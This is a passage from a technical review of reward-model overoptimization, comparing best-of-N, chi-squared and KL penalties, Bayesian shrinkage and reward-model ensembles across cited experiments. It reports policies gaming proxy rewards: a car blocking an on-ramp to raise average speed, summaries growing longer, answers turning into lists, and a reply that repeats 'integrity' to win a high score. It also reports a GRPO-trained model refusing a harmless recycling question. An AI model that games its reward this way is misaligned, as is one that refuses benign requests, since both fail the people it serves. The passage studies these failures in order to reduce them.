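- GSM8K, with 1,319 grade-school maths problems;
- about 200 college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test;
- 512 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems.

Three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters answered the questions, and four reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters scored the answers. Another test used 805 open-ended prompts from AlpacaFarm, with a separate reward model supplying the gold reward. For each prompt, the team generated a pool of at least 4,096 outputs, then drew samples of N outputs from it, with N from 1 to 1,024.

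The experiments compared the adaptive rule with best-of-N, linear weights and soft best-of-N, which draws N outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^(score/β). All four methods improved true reward at first. As N grew, best-of-N and soft best-of-N typically kept raising the proxy score while true reward fell. With linear weights, true reward didn't fall but levelled off early. The adaptive rule generally reached a higher true reward than linear weights and avoided the decline.

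Its advantage varied across tasks and models. It beat all three alternatives on MATH, with Mistral-7B answering and Gemma-RM scoring. It only matched best-of-N on MMLU with Llama-3-3B and Llama-RM, and only matched linear weights on GSM8K with Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-RM. The paper presents these results as curves without a table of values, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

The early levelling off is partly because the paper's linear weights can select only weakly. The best policy under a chi-squared penalty gives no weight to outputs that score below a threshold, and the threshold rises as β falls. The paper's formula for linear weights leaves out the threshold, so even at a tiny β an output's weight is only proportional to its score. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, and β = 0.01. InferenceTimePessimism, which does use a threshold, would drop every output that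 scores below 0.937 and give the top output a weight of 6.3. Without the threshold there is hardly any selection, since the weights range only from 0.89 for the lowest output to 1.11 for the top one.

The adaptive rule also changes the strength of selection along with the shape of the weights. When β is small, the weights are roughly proportional to score^(1/(α − 1)), which is the score itself at α = 2, its square at α = 1.5 and its tenth power at α = 1.1. Choosing a lower α for a prompt therefore makes selection stronger. Soft best-of-N, which keeps exponential weights, might have done as well with a different β for each prompt, but the team did not test this.

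They plotted true reward against proxy score, which is the right comparison, but each curve traces a rising N at a fixed β, and the curve for linear weights stops at a low proxy score. The plot therefore can't show what a stronger chi-squared penalty would do at the scores where best-of-N fails. In a separate test on GSM8K, they fixed N at 1,024 and varied β from 0.001 to 1. At high β, all the weights are close to 1, so the methods gave similar results, as expected. The methods differed only at low β, where soft best-of-N turned into best-of-N and linear weights hardly changed.

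The tail estimate is noisy. Its standard error is about κ divided by the square root of the number of top scores used, or 18% of κ at N = 1,024 and 50% at N = 16. Hsu and colleagues warn that the choice of α may be unreliable below about 50 draws.

### Softer selection with the same divergence

In Khalaf and colleagues' experiment with Reddit summaries, soft best-of-N reduced exploitation without changing the divergence, although they tuned it with access to the true reward. Their result therefore shows the benefit of choosing the right strength, but it does not test the shape of a penalty.

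In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) tested soft best-of-N without that advantage. A 1-billion-parameter Olmo-2 model answered prompts from Attaq, a dataset of questions meant to provoke harmful answers. The team selected among up to 256 answers using either a strong reward model, ArmoRM, or a weaker one, Beaver. For the gold reward, a language model judged how harmless the selected answers were.

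With the weaker reward model, best-of-N outputs became less harmless at large N, and softer selection reduced the loss. The effect was small, since the whole plot runs from about 0.48 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the strong reward model, the plot runs from about 0.50 to 0.85, and best-of-N did not show the same decline. These results are consistent with the paper's theory that when the reward model ranks outputs correctly, softening the selection only gives up true reward.

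This experiment varied almost only the strength of selection. Aminian and colleagues replaced each score with its percentile among 256 sampled answers, and when scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-N already has nearly exponential weights. Their bound on the KL divergence of soft best-of-N never exceeds 1/β, however many outputs the system draws. At 1/β = 8, soft best-of-N with many draws picks an output at the 87.5th percentile on average, as plain best-of-7 does, and their KL divergences are about 1.08 and 1.09. A developer worried about a weak reward model could therefore get much the same protection from plain best-of-7 as from soft best-of-N with 256 draws.

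### Chi-squared penalties on visited states

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, came closer to isolating the effect of the divergence's shape, because they searched for the best coefficient (the equivalent of β) for each penalty. They also varied what the divergence compares. The usual penalty compares the actions two policies would take in the same situation. In a task with many steps, small changes in action can add up to a large change in the states the policy reaches. In one of their simulations, a policy gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at each step, and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the distribution of visited states measures this drift directly.

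Their theorem extends the Cauchy–Schwarz argument to such tasks. If proxy and true reward have a correlation of r under the starting policy, then, with each gain measured in its own standard deviations,

gain in true reward ≥ (score gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)) ÷ r.

If the score gain and the chi-squared divergence are both 1, the guaranteed gain in true reward is 0.63 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.27 at a correlation of 0.5. The divergence must cover visited states as well as actions. They prove that no f-divergence between action distributions alone can give such a guarantee in every task.

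They ran experiments in five settings, each with a proxy that a policy can exploit:

- **Traffic:** the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes. A self-driving car can raise average speed by blocking a motorway on-ramp.
- **Pandemic:** the proxy for choosing lockdown levels omits political costs.
- **Glucose:** the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- **Language model:** a 70-million-parameter reward model supplies the proxy score and an 8-billion-parameter one supplies the gold reward.
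- **Gridworld:** a robot that waters tomatoes also earns proxy reward for standing where all the tomatoes look watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with each penalty at its best coefficient. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
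| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| States, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| States and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| States and actions, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

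Chi-squared is ahead in eight comparisons and KL in five. Chi-squared's clearest advantage is in the gridworld, where it adds at least 2 points when the penalty covers states. When the penalty covers only actions, the two divergences are close in every setting. What the penalty covers often matters more than which divergence it uses. In the glucose task, with either divergence, penalizing only actions does no better than the starting policy, while penalizing states and actions improves true reward by about a third.

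The strength of the penalty can matter more than the choice between chi-squared and KL. In the traffic task, raising the coefficient of the chi-squared penalty on actions from 0.00004 to 0.0001 improved median true reward from −50.84 to −1.29. At the best coefficients, switching between chi-squared and KL changed median true reward by only 0.04.

Laidlaw and colleagues also capped the penalty on each step to keep training stable. In the pandemic task, the cap was 0.1, slightly above the proxy score's standard deviation of 0.08. Chi-squared differs from KL mainly in how steeply it penalizes large weights, so a cap this low may have hidden much of the difference.

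For the language model, the best coefficients were 0.0008 for chi-squared and 0.025 for KL, a 31-fold difference, so comparing them at equal β would have been misleading. In the median run, GPT-4o mini preferred the chi-squared policy's responses to the starting policy's 52.8% of the time, compared with 51.5% for KL. Chi-squared's win rates also varied less over five runs, from 52.0% to 54.0%, while KL's ranged from 11.9% to 53.8% because one run severely exploited the reward model.

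However, the "KL" penalty in that language-model test probably acted as reversed KL rather than the usual KL. The team added the penalty to the training loss instead of subtracting it from each score, which changes its effect. As explained earlier, a penalty in training acts like subtracting β × f′(weight) from an output's score. Differentiating their KL term with respect to an output's log probability gives 1 − 1/weight, which is f′ for reversed KL, up to a constant. Their chi-squared term gives weight − 1/weight, which corresponds to reversed KL plus half of chi-squared.

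This correspondence is exact only when the sampled outputs come from the current policy, so it is approximate under proximal policy optimization, which reuses samples for several updates. Still, the test was closer to comparing reversed KL with and without a chi-squared term than to comparing KL with chi-squared. Reversed KL only weakly limits the probability of top-scored outputs, which may help explain the failed run.

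### Divergences in preference training

Researchers compared divergences in preference training before overoptimization became the main reason to do so. In 2023 Go and colleagues tried several f-divergences as training objectives for language models, and Wang and colleagues extended DPO to penalties other than KL. Wu and colleagues describe such extensions of DPO as showing that the choice of divergence can affect diversity. Greater diversity does not imply less exploitation, since a policy can produce many different outputs that are all overrated. Later work on χPO targeted overoptimization, but its comparison with DPO at equal β did not isolate the effect of the penalty's shape.

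GRPO samples a group of outputs for each prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely. In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) present a version, f-GRPO, that trains the policy to increase the divergence between above-average and below-average outputs. Their experiments do not test the shape or strength of a divergence penalty, which would limit the policy's distance from the reference policy.

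In theory, f-GRPO optimizes the score more strongly than GRPO. Haldar and colleagues prove that an idealized version of f-GRPO with unlimited samples gives below-average outputs no probability and eventually reaches the highest possible score. GRPO always leaves those outputs some probability. Reaching the highest score is desirable if the scores are right, but it does not protect against errors in them.

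Their first experiments used math problems whose final answers could be checked automatically, so the scores contained few errors to exploit. They trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on three datasets and ranked eight methods, including the untrained model, over five benchmarks. Across six divergences, f-GRPO had a better average rank than GRPO in 30 of 36 cases, tied in one and did worse in five. Four of those five were versions based on KL or total variation.

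Their safety experiments used a learned reward model, which the policy could exploit. After GRPO training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model refused even to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint. The team then tried f-HAL, which combines f-GRPO with training on human comparisons. The next table gives the average of a safety score and a usefulness score, with the range over the six divergences.

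| Training method | 7 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.2 | 16.8 |
| f-GRPO | 37.0–54.6 | 26.8–35.0 |
| f-HAL | 53.3–66.3 | 41.2–55.4 |
| Human comparisons only | 51.2–66.1 | 40.7–57.1 |

Most of f-HAL's improvement over GRPO seems to come from the comparisons. Training on them alone, with no reward model to exploit, produced nearly the same range of scores as f-HAL. For a fixed divergence, adding f-GRPO to the comparisons helped in four of six cases for the larger model but hurt in four of six for the smaller one.

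No divergence was consistently best when the policy learned only from the reward model. The chi-squared version of f-GRPO scored highest of the six for the larger model, at 54.6, but second lowest for the smaller one, at 27.2.

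## Does Bayesian shrinkage of the scores remove the problem?

Bayesian shrinkage pulls each score towards a prior mean. If the developer knows how true rewards and errors are distributed, shrinkage removes the expected overestimate of the chosen output's reward. Often it corrects this estimate without changing which output is chosen. It leads to better choices when some scores are less reliable than others, or when extreme scores are usually mistakes. Developers have to estimate that reliability, usually by comparing several reward models, which misses errors that all the models share.

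### Ranking by posterior mean

Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as noisy evidence about an option's true value, an attitude they call "disciplined skepticism". The analyst starts with a prior, which is a distribution for the true values before seeing any estimates, and an error model, which gives the distribution of estimates for each possible true value. Bayes' rule combines these with the estimates to give a posterior distribution for each option's true value. The analyst then ranks the options by their posterior means instead of their raw estimates.

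The calculation is simple if true rewards and errors are independent and normal, and errors average zero. The posterior mean is then

prior mean + k × (score − prior mean),

where k = variance of true reward ÷ (variance of true reward + variance of error).

The factor k lies between 0 and 1. Shrinkage hardly changes a reliable score, which has a k near 1, but moves an unreliable one most of the way to the prior mean. Suppose true rewards and errors both have mean 0 and variance 1, so k is 1/2. The highest of 64 scores averages about 3.3, but the true reward of the output with that score averages only about 1.7. Its posterior mean also averages about 1.7, so the expected disappointment is zero.

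*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that the result holds for any prior and error model, normal or not, provided that both are correct. The estimates determine the posterior means and therefore the winner. Given those estimates, the winner's expected true value is its posterior mean by definition, so the expected disappointment is zero. This holds for every possible set of estimates and therefore on average.

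Raw estimates lack this property even when they are unbiased. Smith and Winkler, whom a reader quotes under the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, explain that a raw estimate is unbiased given the true values, but the analyst knows the estimates, not the true values, when choosing. A posterior mean is unbiased given those estimates.

By the same reasoning, choosing the option with the highest posterior mean is at least as good on average as choosing the one with the highest raw estimate, because no other option has a higher expected true value given the estimates.

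If the prior is very wide, k is close to 1 and the posterior means barely differ from the raw scores. Only the raw scores lead to disappointment, but they lead to very little when true values really are that spread out. With 64 outputs and an error variance of 1, the average disappointment from raw scores falls from 1.7 to 0.23 as the variance of true reward rises from 1 to 100.

### When shrinkage leaves the policy unchanged

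If every score for a prompt has the same error variance, the normal formula applies the same k to all of them and keeps their order, so best-of-N still gives the user the same output. The shrunk scores no longer show amplification in senses (a) and (b), because they give the developer an accurate estimate of that output's worth.

Under a divergence penalty, this kind of shrinkage does no more than a change in β would. The prior mean adds the same constant to every policy's mean score, so it has no effect on which policy is best. What remains is to maximize

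k × mean score − β × divergence.

Dividing by k does not change the best policy, so this is the same as maximizing

mean score − (β/k) × divergence.

Halving every score is therefore equivalent to doubling β, whichever divergence the developer uses. A developer who has already tuned β against true reward gains nothing from rescaling the scores. If the developer sets a fixed limit on the divergence instead of a penalty, multiplying the scores by k has no effect.

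Shrinkage can do more when k varies between prompts. Suppose errors have a variance of 1 on two prompts, but true rewards have a variance of 3 on one and 1/3 on the other. Then k is 0.75 for the first prompt and 0.25 for the second, so shrinkage is equivalent to a penalty three times as strong on the second prompt, which a single β for all prompts can't achieve. Best-of-N is still unaffected, because it compares outputs only within a prompt.

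### When shrinkage changes the choice

Shrinkage can reverse the ranking of two outputs when their scores have different error variances. In an example where true rewards have mean 0 and variance 1, one output scores 2.0 with an error variance of 3, so its shrinkage factor k is 0.25 and its posterior mean is 0.5. Another scores 1.5 with an error variance of 0.5, so its k is 0.67 and its posterior mean is 1.0. Best-of-N on the raw scores returns the first output, whose expected true reward is 0.5 lower.

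No choice of β fixes this. If the two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy, a KL penalty with β = 0.5 makes the first 2.7 times as likely as the second. Doubling β reduces the ratio to 1.6, and a very large β only brings it close to 1. Replacing the scores with posterior means changes the ratio at β = 0.5 to 0.37, which makes the second output more likely.

Heavy-tailed errors can reverse a ranking even when every output has the same error distribution. In the earlier power-law example, where half of all outputs have quality 1 and the rest have quality 0, the posterior mean is 0.94 at a score of 2, 0.59 at 11 and 0.51 at 101. Ranking by posterior mean therefore puts an output that scores 2 above one that scores 101. The normal formula would not produce this reversal even with the correct variances, because its posterior mean always rises with the score.

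When the score is all the developer knows about an output, the posterior mean of its true reward is the calibration curve's value at that score. If the developer replaces every score with its value on the curve, any policy that weights outputs by the new scores alone has a mean true reward equal to its mean new score. Stronger optimization never lowers the mean new score, so it can't lower mean true reward either, and the problem disappears in sense (c) too. But this works only if the curve is accurate at the top of the score range, where developers have the least data.

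### Ensembles of reward models

To shrink unreliable scores more than reliable ones, a developer needs an estimate of the error in each score. The most common approach is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat their disagreement as a sign of error.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. They trained five proxy reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, which changed the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. They then combined the five scores for each output in three ways:

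- the mean;
- the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimization;
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the five scores, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization.

Averaging can let a single faulty model determine which output ranks higher. Suppose that the five models score one output 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score another output 2.5. The first output has the higher mean, 3 to 2.5. The second ranks higher if outputs are compared by their lowest score, 2.5 to 2, or by the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 0.5, 2.5 to 1.

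The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, most of the proxies had 44 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. For best-of-N, the team drew up to 12,500 outputs per prompt. At the largest N, all three ensemble rules achieved about 30% more gold reward than single reward models did on average. When the team flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among annotators, the advantage was up to about 75%. The two conservative rules showed no overoptimization over the tested range, but the mean did when labels were noisy. Gold reward from single models had already passed its peak by the largest N, so using a smaller N with a single model would have narrowed the gap.

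In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. Combining them with a KL penalty of β = 0.01 stopped the decline while barely reducing gold reward. A single reward model needed a β of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and its gold reward then stayed well below what the ensembles reached. The ensembles still helped when each member had 1.3 billion parameters, almost as many as the policy.

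Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, obtained less encouraging results with human comparisons as training data. They suspected that ensemble members resemble one another because they all start from the same pretrained language model. To test this, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and turned each into five reward models, which gave 25 at each size. Reward models of the same size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models pretrained with different seeds chose different winners from the same 16 outputs more than half the time.

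The team then built ensembles of five. The table shows how often the summaries selected by best-of-N beat those of the reference policy, as judged by a larger T5 reward model.

| Scorer (3 billion parameters per model) | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, average | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90% |

These figures use the mean of the five scores, which usually did about as well as any other rule. Taking the lowest score did worse overall. Variety among the ensemble members therefore mattered more here than how their scores were combined, although the combining rule mattered a great deal in Coste and colleagues' noisy-label experiments.

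Rules such as taking the lowest or median score also require the members' scores to have the same zero point, which comparison data don't determine for any prompt. If one member scored every answer to a prompt 5 points below the others, its score would always be the lowest, and the others would have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small training penalty that pushes the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

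Running five large reward models takes a lot of compute, so researchers have since looked for designs that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one network three output layers, each producing its own score. In reinforcement learning with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, this design reduced overoptimization similarly to three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other options, including ensembles whose members differ only in small added sets of parameters (LoRA), and single models made by averaging the parameters of several. It cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted exploitation better than ensembles that differ only in the output layer. These designs save compute by sharing most of the network, which also makes their members more likely to share errors.

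### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found five ways in which policies exploited a whole ensemble of reward models at once. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to roughly 50%, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons were lists. In training for summary quality, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source post. In training for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The reward models all scored these changes as improvements, so differences between their scores did not reveal the problem.

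Their explanation is that ensembles express uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but poorly far from all the examples. Optimization moves outputs far from the examples, where the ensemble members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A judge can share the error if it learned from the same comparisons as the ensembles, as the larger T5 model had. Judging the policies trained by reinforcement learning with PaLM 2, a separate language model, revealed more exploitation than judging them with T5.

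Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2026) consider the best policy under a KL penalty when the score is the mean of n reward models. They prove that the policy's mean true reward approaches what optimizing true reward directly would achieve, with a gap of at most a constant times 1/√n. This holds because the gap is at most a constant times the RMS error of the mean score. Independent errors that average zero partly cancel, unlike errors the models share, so this RMS error is that of a single model divided by √n.

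The constant can be very large. If all scores lie between −B and B, the constant is the standard deviation of true reward times e^(2B/β)/β. If B = 1 and the standard deviation of true reward and the RMS error of each model are both 0.5, then with five models the bound on the gap is 0.83 at β = 1. That bound is informative because the gap could be as large as 2. At β = 0.1, the bound is about 540 million. The theorem therefore shows how quickly averaging helps, but it guarantees little for a developer with a few reward models and a weak penalty.

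The assumption that errors average zero is the more serious limitation. It requires that if a developer repeated the training many times, the scores for each individual output would average to its true reward. A preference for lists that appears in every training run violates it, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic biases to future work. Their calculation extends easily to errors that are partly shared. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, the mean of n models has an error variance of

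ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

The table gives the RMS error of the mean score.

| Correlation between errors | 1 model | 3 models | 5 models | 25 models | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, three models achieve more than half of the error reduction that an unlimited number could. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* reports that earlier work found no gain from adding a fourth or fifth model, which correlated errors would help explain.

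Shared errors also make disagreement a misleading measure of uncertainty. With five models whose errors are independent and have variance 1, the variance among their scores averages 0.8 and the squared error of their mean averages 0.2. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.8, the variance among the scores falls to 0.16 while the squared error of the mean rises to 0.84, so the scores are closer together even though their mean is less accurate.

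Some shared errors come from gaps in the comparisons. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe a dataset in which annotators compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Adding 10 points to every helpful answer's score and subtracting 10 from every refusal's leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the data can't determine the gap between the two groups. A careful Bayesian analysis would show great uncertainty about that gap, but five reward models that start from the same pretrained network may all give it much the same value.

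### Bayesian reward models

One can estimate the uncertainty in a single reward model's parameters instead of training several models. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, do this after ordinary training with the Laplace approximation. They add small trainable matrices to a fixed language model and train them on comparisons. They approximate the posterior distribution of these parameters by a normal distribution that is centred on the trained values and is wide in directions that the data constrain weakly. They treat the score as a linear function of the parameters, which gives a normal distribution for each output's score. The variance of this distribution tends to be larger for outputs unlike the training data.

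The mean of this distribution is the score that the ordinary reward model already gives, so ranking outputs by it would change nothing. In Smith and Winkler's method, a very unreliable score moves almost all the way to the prior mean, but here an unfamiliar output keeps its high score and only the variance around that score grows. One of the paper's examples shows how misleading a high score can be. After long training against an ordinary reward model, a policy answered a request for an example of a generous company by repeating words like "integrity" and "quality" over and over. The proxy score was 7.1 and the gold reward was −0.9.

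The variance helps only if the developer uses it to lower the score. Yang and colleagues subtract a multiple of either the variance or the standard deviation from it. They tested both penalties with a 70-million-parameter proxy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, on 1,000 prompts with 12,500 outputs each. With the ordinary scores, the gold reward of best-of-N fell at large N. Both penalties raised it considerably, and the variance penalty may have had a slight advantage at small N. The penalties also lowered proxy scores most at high KL divergence, as expected if best-of-N was selecting outputs with uncertain scores.

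*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) stays closer to the original form of the Bayesian update than earlier work. It places a prior on an output's reward and updates it from a few demonstrations supplied with the prompt. The prior is conjugate, so the posterior has the same mathematical form and a simple formula gives the update. This lets a developer adjust the reward model to a new standard without retraining it. The demonstrations can correct an error shared across the training data only if they include outputs where that error appears.

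### Best guesses and pessimistic bounds

The penalties of Coste, Yang and their colleagues produce pessimistic bounds, which serve a different purpose from posterior means. A posterior mean is the best guess of an output's worth, and on average it is neither too high nor too low. A pessimistic bound is deliberately too low because it subtracts an amount for uncertainty.

Shrinkage raises scores that are below the prior mean, whereas subtracting one standard deviation of error lowers them further. With a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, a score of −2 with an error variance of 3 shrinks to −0.5, while the subtraction lowers it to about −3.7. This seldom matters for best-of-N, which ignores low-scored outputs, but the two methods can also select different outputs at the top. Suppose that one output has a posterior mean of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and another has a posterior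 mean of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Ranking by posterior mean selects the first, but ranking by a bound one standard deviation below the mean selects the second, by 0.7 to 0.

If the posteriors are correct, the pessimistic rule sacrifices 0.2 points of true reward on average in this case. It may still suit a developer who cares more about avoiding very bad outputs than about getting very good ones. A more common reason for pessimism is that the posteriors are probably wrong. If the prior and error model are guesses, the posterior means contain errors of their own, and choosing the highest one selects for those errors. A penalty that grows with uncertainty partly compensates for this second round of selection. One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objects more broadly that the adjusted values are only new estimates and face the same problem, but this is not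 true when the prior and error model are correct.

### The KL penalty as Bayesian inference

Training with a KL penalty can itself be read as Bayesian inference, a view that Korbak and colleagues put forward in 2022. The best policy gives each output a probability proportional to

reference probability × e^(score/β).

This has the form of Bayes' rule, in which a posterior is proportional to a prior times a likelihood. The reference policy acts as the prior and e^(score/β) as the likelihood. A larger β weakens the likelihood's effect, so the posterior stays closer to the prior.

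This inference determines which output to produce, but it takes each score at face value instead of estimating the output's true reward given that the score may be wrong. In the earlier example, this policy preferred, at every β, the output that scored 2.0, although that output's posterior mean was half its rival's. The two kinds of inference can be combined. Among policies that use only the information in the scores and their error variances, the one that maximizes the expected value of mean true reward − β × KL divergence weights outputs exponentially in their posterior means.

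### Bounded scores as a cheap substitute

A developer who can't estimate reliability can still limit the effect of extreme scores by clipping them or by passing every score through a function that levels off. A common choice is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which turns scores of 0, 4 and 8 into 0.5, 0.982 and 0.9997.

The logistic function is steepest at a score of zero, where its slope is 1/4. For outputs that score close to zero, logistic scores with β = 0.1 therefore have nearly the same effect as raw scores with β = 0.4. The effects differ greatly at high scores. The raw scores give an output that scores 8 about 22,000 times the weight of one that scores 4, while the logistic scores give it about 1.2 times the weight.

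This amounts to guessing that the calibration curve rises and then flattens. The guess is reasonable if high scores are mostly error, but if they are mostly right, it leaves the policy little incentive to prefer an excellent output to a good one. The transformation applies the same function to every output, so it can't lower an unreliable score without also lowering a reliable score of the same value. Like clipping, it doesn't correct the ranking, and it has no effect on best-of-N.

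Transforming an ensemble's scores before averaging them can change the ranking. The output with scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7 beat the one with five scores of 2.5 when the raw scores were averaged. After the logistic transformation, their means are 0.904 and 0.924, so the second output wins. The transformation limits how far one faulty member can raise the mean, and it doesn't require an estimate of variance. As with using the lowest score, the members' scores must share the same zero point.

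### Where the prior comes from

The remedy needs a prior and an error model, and Ben-Haim asks where an analyst would get them. A wrong prior weakens the guarantee. Suppose again that true rewards and errors both have a variance of 1, but the developer believes that true rewards have a variance of 3. The developer then uses k = 0.75 instead of 0.5 and expects the winner of 64 outputs to be worth about 2.5. It is worth about 1.7, so half of the original disappointment remains. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests that people usually err in this direction, since those who know little tend to choose priors that are too wide.

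The choice of output can be less sensitive to the prior than the estimate of its value. If the prior mean is 0, the output that scores 1.5 has a higher posterior mean than the one that scores 2.0 for any prior variance below 7. With a prior variance of 1, it stays ahead for any prior mean below 1.2. A developer can run this check without settling on a single prior.

Ben-Haim's own proposal does without a prior. The analyst sets a minimum acceptable value and chooses the option that would still reach it under the largest errors. An option's robustness is

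(estimate − minimum acceptable value) ÷ typical size of its error.

If the minimum is 1.0 and the typical size of an error is taken to be its standard deviation, the output that scores 2.0 has a robustness of 0.58 and the one that scores 1.5 has a robustness of 0.71, so the second is safer. If the minimum is above about 1.15, the first is safer, because the second output's score then exceeds the minimum by too little for its smaller errors to compensate. The method replaces the prior with a judgement about what is good enough, but it still requires an estimate of how reliable each score is.

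Another option is to estimate the prior from the estimates themselves, an approach known as hierarchical Bayes. Gelman notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and one he co-wrote independently at about the same time both use it. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates the approach with a game. Ten boxes contain gold coins, and each has a number on it. One box is marked 50 and contains exactly 50 coins. The other nine are marked 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each of these numbers is the true count plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die.

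The true counts in the nine boxes probably vary little, because the nine numbers have a variance of about 72 and the dice alone would produce about 67. Subtracting gives a variance of about 5 for the true counts and a k of 0.07. The nine numbers average 48.6, so the box marked 60, which looks best, has an estimated 49.4 coins, slightly fewer than the box marked 50. The author of the game had actually put 45 coins in each of the nine.

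The calculation works because the players know how large the errors are. A developer can easily find the variance of a reward model's scores by sampling reference outputs, but not how much of that variance is error. Labeling a modest number of outputs can provide an estimate of that share. If k is 0.5 and the scores have a variance of 2, regressing accurate labels for 500 outputs on their scores gives k to within about 0.04. Random noise in the labels widens this margin but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as the noise is unrelated to the scores.

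A random sample of labelled outputs determines the overall slope of the calibration curve much better than its shape at the top. Of 500 random outputs, about five fall in the top 1% of scores, where best-of-64 makes nearly half of its selections. A developer can do better by scoring many outputs and labelling mostly the highest-scored ones. Another reader of the essay similarly advises examining the apparently best options most closely before making any decision. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps moving towards outputs that the first sample did not contain, so the developer has to collect new labels during training.
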